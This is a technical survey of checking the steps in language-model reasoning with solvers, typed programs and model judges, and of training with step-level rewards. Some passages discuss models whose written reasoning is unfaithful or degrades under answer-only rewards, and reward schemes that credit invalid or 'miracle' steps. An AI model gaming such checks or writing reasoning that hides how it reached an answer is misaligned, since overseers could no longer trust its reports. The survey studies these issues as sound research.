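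A rule check applies the named rule to the premises and tests whether this gives exactly the stated result. Suppose a model solving 2x = 4 writes "subtract 2 from both sides, so x = 2". The result is right, but the rule gives 2x − 2 = 4 − 2. The model used subtraction to remove a factor, which worked only because 4 − 2 equals 4 ÷ 2. The table shows the same mistake on two equations.

| Premise | Result | Entailment check | Rule check |
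| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x = 4 | x = 2 | passes: no number has 2x = 4 and x ≠ 2 | fails |
| 2x = 10 | x = 8 | fails: x = 5 is a counterexample | fails |

The rule check finds the bad method even when the answer is right, but a strict one also rejects harmless shortcuts. A model that subtracts 3 from both sides of x + 3 = 10 will usually write x = 7, whereas the rule gives x + 3 − 3 = 10 − 3. The designer has to decide how much simplification to allow. The rule check can also be combined with the entailment check. The training system in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) records separately which results pass the entailment check and which pass both.

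An entailment check accepts any result when the premises contradict each other, because no values satisfy them all. From x = 3 and x = 4, the solver would accept x = 100. A checker should therefore also test whether the premises can all be true together. A valid proof by contradiction would fail this test because its premises are meant to conflict, so the checker also needs a record of which assumptions are temporary.

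Both checks need steps in a formal language. A language model can judge steps in ordinary prose, as in PARC, but its judgment doesn't prove that a step is correct. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models as judges of difficult proofs. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent Olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 was the best judge, with an accuracy of 86.5% (the average of its accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect ones). It scored 70.6% at finding the first error in a solution.

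Weaker judges approved almost every step. GPT-4.1's average accuracy was 56.2%, and its two published scores imply that it caught about 14% of the incorrect steps. The grading was stricter than an entailment check, because Pandit and colleagues counted even valid inferences from an earlier mistake as incorrect.

### Types and units

Some checks don't need a solver or a judge. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) starts from the Curry–Howard correspondence, in which a proposition in logic corresponds to a type of data and a proof to a program that produces data of that type. The practical version is much simpler. GPT-5 reads a word problem and writes a short program that lists the numbers in the question with their units, the operations and the answer. For a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 berries and 67 loose ones, the operations are 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187, all in the unit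 "count".

A second program checks each operation's inputs and units. Adding requires identical units, multiplying by dollars gives dollars, and the program doesn't allow division by dollars. That rule is too strict, since dividing 30 dollars by 3 dollars is the natural way to find how many 3-dollar tickets someone can buy. The program also misses many errors that don't affect units. In Ana's ticket problem, 3 × 8 dollars = 26 dollars has the right units, and so does adding two prices that should be subtracted.

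The program then applies one of two tests to the whole solution. The relaxed test requires a path of typed operations from the given numbers to the answer, and valid inputs for at least 30% of the operations. The strict test raises this share to 80%. It also requires the numbers to be consistent, and the units to be consistent in at least 80% of operations. The paper gives different thresholds elsewhere. The system generates several solutions to each question and takes the most common answer among those that pass. If none pass, it gives no answer.

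In one example, Joseph spends 500 dollars in May and 60 dollars less in June, and the task is to find the total. The typed program labelled the 60 as a count, so the step 500 − 60 subtracted a count from dollars. The answer, 940 dollars, was correct, and the solution passed the relaxed test but failed the strict one. The question gives the 60 in dollars, so the reasoning was fine and only the label was wrong, although Perrier presents this as invalid reasoning behind a right answer.

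The table shows the results on 199 GSM8K problems.

| Test | Accepted runs that were correct | Rejected runs that were correct | Questions with an accepted run | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relaxed | 511 of 586 (87.2%) | 251 of 614 (40.9%) | 140 | 69.8% |
| Strict | 471 of 514 (91.6%) | 291 of 686 (42.4%) | 112 | 54.3% |

The baseline scored 19.6%. Perrier credits the 50-point improvement to the filter, but in the baseline GPT-5 gave answers without steps. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of writing steps from the benefit of checking them.

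The run totals could help separate the two, but they don't match the stated sampling. Three runs for each of 199 questions would make 597 runs, but both rows of the table add up to 1,200. At three runs each, the 140 questions with an accepted run could supply at most 420 accepted runs, not the 586 reported. About six runs per question would fit better.

The paper's figures are inconsistent, so they don't show how much the filter contributed. Taken at face value, 762 of the 1,200 runs were correct, or 63.5%. A typical unchecked run would then be far better than the baseline, and most of the improvement would come from writing the steps. But the paper also reports that voting over all runs, without the filter, gave only 35.7%. With three runs per question, a vote can fail only if at most one run is right, so that score would allow at most 57% of runs to be correct.

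The gap between accepted and rejected runs is better evidence that the filter is useful, but truncated output may explain part of it. GPT-5's output was often cut off during development, and a truncated program would tend to fail the check and leave the problem unsolved. The relaxed test also left 59 questions unanswered. Of the other 140 answers, 139 were correct, assuming unanswered questions were scored as wrong.

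### Supplying missing premises

An entailment check can't use background knowledge unless someone writes it down. The VeriCoT system, described by Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, has a language model do this. The model translates each step into a formula of first-order logic, and the solver Z3 compares the formula with those already established:

1. If the established formulas imply that the step is false, the system reports a contradiction.
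2. If they imply the step, it passes.
3. Otherwise, the model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The system discards any that conflict with what is established. If the rest still don't imply the step, it reports the step as ungrounded.

It also reports steps it can't translate. In the paper's main example, the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies for benefits in 2023.

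| Step | Premise added | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | the same statement | question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth | common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | source document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | none needed | |

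If the second step had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", the system should call it ungrounded under Feng and colleagues' own definitions, though they say it would report a contradiction. The added premise implies only that Charlie is at most 18, so he could still be 14. To show that the step is false, the system would need another premise that gives a minimum age.

They tested VeriCoT on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solutions to 400 logic puzzles from ProofWriter, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ and 367 tax-law questions from SARA. The fourth column below is calculated from their other figures.

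| Questions | Solutions that passed | Correct, among those that passed | Correct, among those that failed | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

The paper calls a pass a strong predictor of a correct answer, which is true for the logic puzzles. On the biomedical questions, only about 86 solutions passed, and they were only about four percentage points more likely to be correct than those that failed. Most solutions failed on each of the three datasets, and most of the failed solutions had the right answer.

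Adding premises was essential, since without them only 3.3% of solutions passed on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. But a model looking for premises to support a step may invent one just to make the step pass, so VeriCoT can have another model judge the premises. It found 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset, and 87% to 96% of the premises taken from the question or document well grounded.

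Some of the failures are real errors. VeriCoT reported a contradiction in a biomedical solution that stated that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and then concluded that they could carry drugs made of much larger molecules. Other steps failed because the formal language could not express them, such as the remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications".

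A step can also pass because its translation is trivially true. In one ProofWriter puzzle, a step concluded that the mouse is big because the tiger visits the mouse and anything that visits the mouse makes it big. The translation turned this into the conditional "if the tiger visits the mouse, and if any visitor makes the mouse big, then the mouse is big." That formula is always true, so the solver would accept it without any premises, and it doesn't assert that the mouse is big. The next two steps had the same form. All three passed, although an earlier step in the solution had failed.

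When the system reported errors to the model and asked for a revision, the share of solutions that passed verification rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ and from 15.2% to 25.2% on SARA, perhaps because the revisions removed unsupported remarks. Answer accuracy changed little, by −1.7, +0.6 and +1.4 points respectively.

### Dividing the work between a program and a model

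VeryTrace, the system by Zhong and colleagues with a catch-all rule for deductions, lets a program check what it can and sends the rest to a language model. It keeps a record of named quantities, such as a robot's position, and updates it after each step. There are four types of step:

- A compute step contains an expression such as x = 2 × 15. A program evaluates it and compares the value with the one in the solution.
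- An assume step takes a premise from the context. A model judges whether it fits.
- A deduce step names a rule, premises and a claim. A model judges whether the claim follows by that rule.
- A conclude step gives the final answer. A model judges whether it follows from the earlier claims.

A program also checks that each step cites only earlier lines. Constraints, such as keeping a robot off a certain square, must hold after every step. A program tests the constraints that have an executable form, and a model judges the rest.

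The model that translates a solution might overlook a constraint that the solution violates. To prevent this, VeryTrace first has a model extract the facts, assumptions and constraints from the question alone. But during translation, VeryTrace instructs the model to add any assumptions it finds in the solution, so a false assumption can still become part of the context used to check the solution.

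If a check fails, the system sends the location and type of the error to the original model, which revises its solution, for up to five rounds. After the last round the system returns the latest answer, even if it never passed. The results therefore measure the whole process of checking and revising, not the reliability of verified answers.

Zhong and colleagues tested VeryTrace on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, 300 tasks in which a robot has to reach a target on a grid, and CLUTRR, a benchmark about family relationships. They compared it with two methods that use only prompts. In the stronger one, Chain-of-Verification, a model writes questions to check its own draft.

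| Model | Method | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | CLUTRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | unaided | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | VeryTrace | 26.7% | 36.3% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | unaided | 53.3% | 40.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | VeryTrace | 80.0% | 78.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | unaided | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Chain-of-Verification | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
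| Qwen3-Next Thinking | VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

Qwen3-Next Thinking did all the translating and judging for VeryTrace, so the first two models received feedback from a stronger one. The fairest comparison is in the last three rows, where every method uses the same model. On AIME, VeryTrace solved two more problems than the unaided model and one more than Chain-of-Verification, too few to show much. On CLUTRR, VeryTrace and Chain-of-Verification are level. The paper reports 1,048 questions for that test, but several of the percentages are impossible with that number and would fit 300. The clear improvement is in planning, where a program can track the robot's position exactly.

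Two further experiments removed parts of the system. Without separate context extraction, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7% on AIME, a difference of one problem, and from 94.7% to 88.4% on the easiest planning tasks. It rose slightly on CLUTRR, from 69.3% to 70.7%.

In the other experiment, a model took over the program's checks of constraints and calculations:

| Task | Program and model | Model only |
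| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Planning, small grid | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Planning, medium grid | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Planning, large grid | 82.0% | 77.0% |
| CLUTRR | 69.4% | 67.9% |

The program's checks helped most on AIME and the larger grids. Without them, average accuracy in planning was still 86.7%, compared with 60.3% for the unaided model. Most of the gain must therefore come from other parts of the system, such as the structured steps, the model's judgements and the retries. The experiments don't include a model that gets five more attempts without any diagnosis, which would show how much the retries matter.

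The share of checks a program could handle varied widely by dataset and type of step. On AIME, a program handled 80.7% of the checks on compute steps but only 10.8% of those on constraints. On CLUTRR, it handled only 2.8% and 0.8%, so VeryTrace relied there almost entirely on one language model judging another's output.

### Checking during the reasoning

VeriCoT and VeryTrace check a solution only once it is complete, when an early mistake may already have affected everything after it. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step before the model builds on it. Each step has a context (facts from the question and earlier results), an explanation that includes any unstated background knowledge, such as "a father is a parent", and a conclusion. GPT-4o mini translates the step into formulas, and Z3 tests whether the context and explanation imply the conclusion.

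The step's score is a weighted average of two parts. The fidelity part is 1 if the premises come from the question, any common-sense additions are acceptable, and all of them can be true together. Otherwise it is 0. The verification part is 1 if the solver proves the conclusion and 0 if it refutes it or the translation keeps failing. If the solver neither proves nor refutes the conclusion, the step gets partial credit, on the grounds that the problem may be too hard for the solver. But when a conclusion doesn't follow, the premises usually neither prove nor refute it, so under this description it would get partial credit too.

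A step passes if it scores at least 0.8 and the average score for the solution so far is at least 0.5. If a step fails, the model receives the solver's diagnosis and rewrites the step. After two failed attempts, the system keeps the best-scoring version and moves on, so a finished solution can still contain unverified steps.

The table shows averages over eight sets of logic, legal and science questions.

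| Model | Correct answers, before → after | Correct with every step verified, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 19.4% → 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.0% → 75.1% | 23.8% → 41.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 26.1% → 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3% → 70.6% | 16.3% → 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% |
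| Mistral 7B | 49.6% → 52.8% | 18.4% → 29.8% |

The second column of results improved much more than the first. This is partly because LogicTrack rewrites steps until the solver accepts them, and the same kind of check then provides the score. Accuracy sometimes fell even as more steps were verified. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 75.3% while the share of unverified steps fell from 44.7% to 16.3%. For GPT-4o mini on LogiQA, a test of logical reading comprehension, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 54.5% while the share of unverified steps fell from 46.3% to 16.1%.

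Hu and colleagues also tested each part of the score separately on the tax-law questions. For GPT-4o mini, fidelity alone raised accuracy by 10.7 points and verification alone by 12.9. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 11.0 points from fidelity and 9.6 from verification. So checking where the premises came from improved the answers about as much as checking the logic. As with VeryTrace, some of each gain could come from the extra attempts.

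### What a pass establishes about the answer

If every step in a solution passes an entailment check, the answer is correct under four conditions:

- the facts at the start are true, including any that the model recalled or the checker added;
- no temporary assumption is still open at the end;
- the formulas mean the same as the sentences they replace;
- the last line answers the question.

The first derived line follows from true statements, so it is true. The next line follows from those statements and perhaps the first derived line, so it is also true. The same reasoning applies to every later line, including the answer.

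The solver checks only whether each line follows from earlier ones, so it would accept correct calculations that use a miscopied price. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) lists other ways to get a valid verdict on the wrong problem. The translation may leave out a premise, reverse an implication or introduce contradictory assumptions.

A rule check adds nothing to this guarantee. In the first equation, x = 2 is correct whatever method the model named. The rule check helps predict whether the same method will fail on the next problem. A failed check is weak evidence against an answer, because the cause may be a missing premise or a poor translation.

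When a language model does some of the checking, a solution that passes is more likely to be sound, but not certain to be. How likely depends on what share of the solutions were sound to begin with. In a separate test on GSM8K solutions, VeryTrace accepted 88.6% of the correct solutions and 9.7% of the flawed ones. If half of all solutions are sound, about 90% of those it accepts will be sound. If only one in ten is sound, as might happen on very hard problems, that figure falls to about half.

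A checker may work less well on hard problems than on easy ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding first errors on an older, easier benchmark, but only 37.3 when Pandit and colleagues tested it on their Olympiad proofs.

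## Training models on checked steps

Reinforcement learning can use a checker's results to change how a model reasons. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several solutions to the same problem and a program gives each a reward. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, suppose a solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight solutions are correct, those two have an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six about −0.58.

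### Rewarding only the answer

If the reward depends only on the answer, every step in a solution gets the same advantage, whether or not it is valid. In Ana's ticket problem, training would reinforce both wrong calculations. When a solution's answer is wrong, training would discourage its valid steps along with its mistakes. *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) points out that this is a particular problem when the answer is a simple value a model could guess.

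Some of this averages out over many solutions, since valid steps usually lead to right answers more often than invalid ones do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that rewarding correct answers can teach a model the correct steps if the problem has a suitable structure. But if the model starts out poor, correct steps may not lead to correct answers often enough, and training can settle on a worse method.

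Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 tasks, rewarding only its answers. To test how complete its reasoning was, they removed the answer and asked another model to work it out, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question. On 17 tasks, the two results agreed less often after training than before. On a matrix manipulation task, the model's accuracy could improve while its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

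### One reward for the whole solution

PRoSFI, the system in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, includes formal checks in the reward. The model reasons freely in prose, then writes a structured list of steps, each with fewer than five premises, a conclusion in formal logic and a named rule. A prover checks whether each step's premises entail its conclusion, but the reward doesn't depend on the rule's name. In the paper's sample response, one step names two rules, although the prompt asks for one.

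The whole solution gets a single reward:

- 1 if the answer is correct and every step passes;
- 0.3 if the answer is correct but at least one step fails;
- 0.1 if the format is valid but the answer is wrong;
- 0 otherwise.

A solution with one bad step out of twenty therefore gets the same reward as one with twenty bad steps, and its nineteen good steps also get the lower reward.

The structured list is a compromise. When the model had to write complete Lean proofs instead, only 14% of its responses to hard problems earned the full reward. Most proofs that Lean accepted used a single general-purpose command and had little to do with the prose.

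The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and 769 training problems from ProverQA, a set of logic questions that a program generated with the help of a language model. The table compares PRoSFI with training on answers alone. A response counts as sound if its answer is correct and another language model judges its reasoning valid.

| Test | Correct, answer reward | Sound, answer reward | Correct, PRoSFI | Sound, PRoSFI |
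| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProverQA, hard | 91.3% | 22.0% | 93.0% | 76.1% |
| ProverQA, extra hard | 87.0% | 11.9% | 91.9% | 56.1% |
| Knights and Knaves, 8 people | 94.3% | 47.9% | 97.4% | 80.9% |

Before training, the model answered 46.0% of the hard problems correctly, and 9.0% of its responses were sound. Rewarding correct answers doubled its accuracy, but about three quarters of its correct answers still had invalid reasoning. In one case, the model concluded that someone called Miracle was selfless because Miracle was community-oriented, which the premises did not imply.

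PRoSFI's gains in soundness are probably too large to be explained by the judge's errors. A hand check of 20 judgements found the judge accurate, though slightly too strict on PRoSFI's responses. A response that earns the full reward can still contain unsound prose, because the list of steps may leave out part of the reasoning.

### A separate signal for each step

PROOF-R1, the training system by Zhang, Mao and colleagues, records entailment checks and rule checks separately. It also has the model reason freely and then list its steps. A step is a triple (D, c, ρ), where D lists the premises, c is the conclusion and ρ is one of nine rules. The last step matches its conclusion to one of the answer options.

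The verifier reads the steps in order and keeps two stores of accepted conclusions. A conclusion enters the semantic store if it passes the entailment check, and the rule store only if it also passes the rule check. Steps can always cite the question's premises, but they can cite an earlier conclusion only if it is in the store for the check being run. If a step is valid but names the wrong rule, later steps that cite it can pass the entailment check but not the rule check.

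The verifier gives each step four verdicts. Besides the entailment and rule checks, it tests whether the step is correctly formatted and whether it makes progress, meaning that its conclusion is not just a repetition, a restated premise or a statement that is always true.

A step earns 0 if its format is wrong, 0.1 if the format is right but the entailment check fails, 0.3 if it passes the entailment check but fails the rule or progress check, and 1 if it passes all four. Some rules are harder to apply than others, so the system subtracts from each reward a running average of recent rewards for the same rule, kept between 0.3 and 0.7.

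The system assigns credit for the answer separately. It calculates the answer's advantage as in GRPO, traces the citations backward from the last step, and gives that advantage only to the steps on this trace. A step that the answer doesn't use gets none of this credit, but it doesn't fail the whole solution as it would in the test for logical closure.

For an ordinary step, the total is

advantage = 3 × (step's reward − rule's average) + answer's advantage, if the answer uses the step.

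PROOF-R1 applies this total to the tokens of that step. It gives tokens in the free reasoning no advantage, so it trains the list directly and changes the free reasoning only through updates to the network that produces both.

### A five-step example

Suppose a question states that Fae is a cat, every cat is a carnivore, every dog is a carnivore, every carnivore hunts and every cat purrs. It asks whether Fae hunts. If four of eight sampled solutions give the right answer, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. The table shows one of these solutions, with a running average of 0.5 for every rule.

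| Step | Conclusion | Premises | Reward minus average | Answer's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fae is a carnivore | Fae is a cat; every cat is a carnivore | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Fae is a dog | step 1; every dog is a carnivore | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | Fae purrs | Fae is a cat; every cat purrs | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Fae hunts | step 1; every carnivore hunts | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
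| 5 | the answer is "true" | step 4 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |

Step 2 is invalid, because being a carnivore doesn't make Fae a dog. Its total is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2, so training discourages it. Steps 1 and 4 each get 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. With a reward for the answer alone, all five steps would each have got 1.

Step 3 is valid but unused, and it still gets 1.5. Training therefore encourages it, though less than the steps that support the answer. The progress check doesn't prevent this, because "Fae purrs" is a new conclusion.

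The scheme can also give credit to an invalid step. Suppose the question added that every dog hunts, and step 4 cited this and step 2. Step 2 is in neither store, so steps 4 and 5 would fail as well. But the backward trace follows the citations even when the steps fail, so step 2 would receive the answer's advantage, for a total of −1.2 + 1 = −0.2. If only two of the eight answers were right, the total would be −1.2 + 1.73 = 0.53, and training would reinforce the invalid step. (The system also limits some of these values before updating the model, which could change the balance.)

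*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses a simpler scheme that marks every command after the first error as wrong. In the table, it would penalise steps 3 to 5, although none of them uses step 2. The scheme makes more sense for Lean scripts, where each command usually works on the state left by earlier commands.

### Results on ProverQA

After PROOF-R1 training, 96.56% of Qwen3-8B's steps on the full ProverQA test of 681 problems passed the entailment check, and 94.36% passed the rule check. With a reward for answers alone, the rates were 94.22% and 82.23%. A reimplementation of PRoSFI reached 95.13% and 89.28%. PROOF-R1 therefore mainly improved how often the model applied the named rule correctly, since nearly all the steps were already valid.

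Zhang, Mao and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tested it on the hard problems:

| Model | Training | Correct answers | Entailment checks passed | Rule checks passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | full system | 92.63% | 93.55% | 90.22% |
| Qwen3-8B | no verification | 90.28% | 82.52% | 57.73% |
| Qwen3-8B | no backward trace | 89.61% | 93.55% | 85.71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | full system | 44.89% | 58.74% | 19.38% |
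| Qwen2.5-7B | no verification | 37.86% | 40.16% | 11.65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no backward trace | 41.37% | 44.18% | 16.69% |

Without verification, Qwen3-8B's rule-check rate fell by more than 32 points, but its accuracy fell by only slightly more than two. Its answers evidently depended little on whether the listed steps followed their named rules. The model may have reached most of its answers in the free reasoning, before it wrote the list.

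The version without verification also did worse on rule checks than ordinary training on answers, which reached 73.26% on the same problems. Crediting steps because the answer cites them, without checking them, may have encouraged careless citations.

Qwen2.5-7B passed fewer than one rule check in five even with the full system. That low pass rate overstates the number of separate mistakes, because one wrongly named rule also makes later steps that rely on it fail. But the model's accuracy was only 44.89%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among "true", "false" and "uncertain".

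All the models in these experiments have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones. Qwen3-8B already answers about 96% of the full test correctly when trained on answers alone, which leaves little room for improvement.

### Transfer to other problems

Zhang, Mao and colleagues then tested the models on two other sets of logic problems without further training. The table compares the original models with the trained ones.

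| Model and test | Correct answers | Entailment checks passed | Rule checks passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, FOLIO | 88.89% → 90.85% | 64.46% → 82.58% | 38.87% → 59.70% |
| Qwen3-8B, ProofWriter | 80.89% → 94.89% | 77.07% → 97.57% | 51.78% → 85.46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FOLIO | 49.67% → 62.75% | 68.97% → 69.30% | 15.04% → 28.47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ProofWriter | 48.67% → 67.33% | 66.42% → 72.96% | 15.55% → 31.27% |

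Some of FOLIO's human-written problems need rules about "every" and "some" that did not appear in training but were listed in the prompt. After training, Qwen3-8B passed 63% of rule checks on steps that used these rules, up from 35% before. It answered only three more of the 153 FOLIO problems correctly, too few to mean much.

On ProofWriter, its accuracy rose by 14 points, so accuracy gains are not always small. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose more than the entailment rate on both tests. However, the transfer experiments don't include a model trained only on answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from checking steps.

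### Premises that are already formal

PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 both give the model every premise and answer option in formal logic as well as in English. This removes the need to translate the question, one of the hardest parts of checking prose. Zhang, Mao and colleagues replaced Z3 with three other tools and got identical pass rates for Qwen2.5-7B. This is good evidence that the solver works, but all four tools used the same formulas, so the comparison doesn't test translation.

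Formal premises can also make the questions easier. In a related system, *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adding them raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six sets of logic questions from 80.70% to 90.00% without any training. Training on answers then raised it to 92.70%, but training with random rewards raised it to 91.94%, so most of the small gain from training didn't depend on knowing which answers were right.

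VeriLogic has the model argue separately that a statement is true, that it is false and that the premises don't settle the matter. Lean checks the proofs in the first two arguments, and each argument gets its own credit in addition to the credit for the answer. This raised accuracy to 93.67%. When Chen and colleagues applied each argument's credit to the whole response, accuracy was 90.76%. When they swapped the credits for the "true" and "false" arguments, accuracy fell to 72.75%, which was lower than with no detailed credit.

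In *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang et al., 2026), the model translates the premises itself. A solver then checks that the translation is consistent and gives a unique answer, though a wrong translation could pass both tests. The reward combines the answer's accuracy with solver checks on the steps, and favours "novel" steps, which follow from the premises but not from the earlier steps and the puzzle's basic setup alone.

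Requiring each step to be novel discourages padding, but it can also exclude useful deductions. Suppose a puzzle has three houses, and the model has shown that the red one is neither the first nor the second. "The red house is the third" follows from those steps and the setup, so it is not novel, even if the answer depends on it.

The method still clearly improved answers. Qwen3-8B was more accurate than with training on answers in the same format: 77.9% versus 70.9% on logic-grid puzzles, 73.9% versus 67.3% on law-school admission questions, and 93.1% versus 77.1% on Knights and Knaves. These tests left more room for improvement than ProverQA. Without the reward for novelty, accuracy on the logic-grid puzzles and law-school admission questions was lower than with training on answers alone.

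### Credit by dependency without formal proofs

PROOF-R1 takes its dependencies from the model's own citations, which may be wrong. For agents that run commands on a computer, a program can observe some dependencies directly. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) gives more weight to a command if it changed something that the final test checks, or supplied information for such a change.

Ordinary mathematical prose has no such record. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the links between steps as support, context or restatement. The answer starts with a credit of 1, which passes backward through the graph. Each step divides its credit among its parents, with less for context than for support and nothing for restatement. For example, if a step with a credit of 1 has two supporting parents and one contextual parent with half the weight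 of each, they receive 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

A wrong step can support everything after it, so Zhou and colleagues also measure how much each step changes the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. They combine the two measures to adjust each step's share of the answer's advantage.

Compared with ordinary training on answers, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 2.0 to 3.7 points on four sets of mathematics problems and shortened its responses by 8% to 31%. The share of steps with no path to the answer fell from 20–25% to about 5.5%. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the graph's credits among the steps of each solution, average accuracy dropped from 81.9% to 79.1%, so it mattered which steps received the credit.

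But this method doesn't check whether a step is valid. A "miracle step" that writes the correct value without justification could score very well, because it makes the correct answer much more likely and the final line depends on it.

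## How the written steps relate to the network's computation

If every step in a solution passes a check, the solution supports its answer however the network arrived at it. A model could guess an answer and then write a valid derivation of it. To ask whether written steps reflect the network's computation, it helps to separate three claims:

- A network could compute an answer by producing one step at a time.
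- Models benefit from writing intermediate steps.
- The premises a model cites for a step are the ones its computation used.

Each of these claims could be true without the next. For example, a model might benefit from writing steps but use different lines from the ones it cites.

### Computing one node per token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention retrieves information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes it. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. The fixed number of layers limits how many successive calculations the model can do before it has to output a token. Once it has written a result, it can retrieve that result and start again at the first layer.

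Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove that this is enough to evaluate a large class of computation graphs. A computation graph is a directed acyclic graph whose sources hold n input symbols. Every other node applies a function to the values of its parents, and all values come from a finite alphabet. The graph's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the number of arrows on the longest path from an input to an output. The theorem has two main assumptions:

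- The size of the graph grows no faster than some power of n.
- A feed-forward network of moderate size can approximate each node's function, using numbers stored with about log n bits.

Then for every n, some transformer computes the graph's output for all inputs of n symbols, and the number of tokens it writes is at most proportional to the graph's size.

The proof constructs this transformer. It puts the nodes in topological order, with parents before children, and has the network write one node's value per token:

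1. The position in the text determines which node comes next. The network's encoding of that position lists the node's function and its parents, in order.
2. For each parent, a separate part of the attention layer retrieves that parent's value.
3. The feed-forward layers apply the function.
4. The network writes the result as the next token.

If all the earlier values are correct, the next one is too, so the whole sequence is correct by induction.

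This is almost exactly an atomic step, with the parents as premises, the function as the operation and the token as the result. This network uses exactly the listed premises, because attention retrieves nothing else. But the theorem shows only that such a network exists, not that training would produce it. Xu and Sato also allow a different network for each input length and build the graph into it, whereas a language model has to work out from the question which steps to take.

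In latent reasoning, the network feeds its activations back into itself instead of writing tokens. Activations can hold many values at once, so each round can compute every node in the inference graph whose parents have already been computed. The number of rounds is then proportional to the graph's depth, not its size, but the network may need many more parameters.

For example, suppose the task is to find the largest of the digits 3, 5, 2, 6, 1, 4, 8 and 7 by comparing two at a time.

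| Stage | Latent reasoning | Written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| compare the four pairs of digits | 5, 6, 4 and 8 together | 5, then 6, then 4, then 8 |
| compare the winners | 6 and 8 together | 6, then 8 |
| compare the last two | 8 | 8 |
| total | 3 rounds | 7 tokens |

With 1,024 digits, the totals would be 10 rounds and 1,023 tokens. The saving disappears if each step depends on the one before it. In the cycling problem, eight lines have premises and the longest path has six arrows, so latent reasoning would save little.

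Latent reasoning also leaves no text to check. To find out which latent steps depend on which earlier ones, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) replaces the activations at one step and measures the effect on later steps.

### Why writing steps helps

Xu and Sato also trained networks on four tasks and taught the versions that wrote out their reasoning to follow explicit algorithms. The table shows the networks' accuracy with different numbers of steps.

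| Task | Written, 16 steps | Written, 32 steps | Written, 64 steps | Latent, 8 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| combine a sequence of operations from a mathematical group | 0.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| decide whether two points in a network are connected | 81.4% | 88.2% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| evaluate an arithmetic expression | 47.6% | 48.2% | 82.5% | 99.7% |
| find the cheapest way to turn one string into another | 80.9% | 87.5% | 94.8% | 90.7% |

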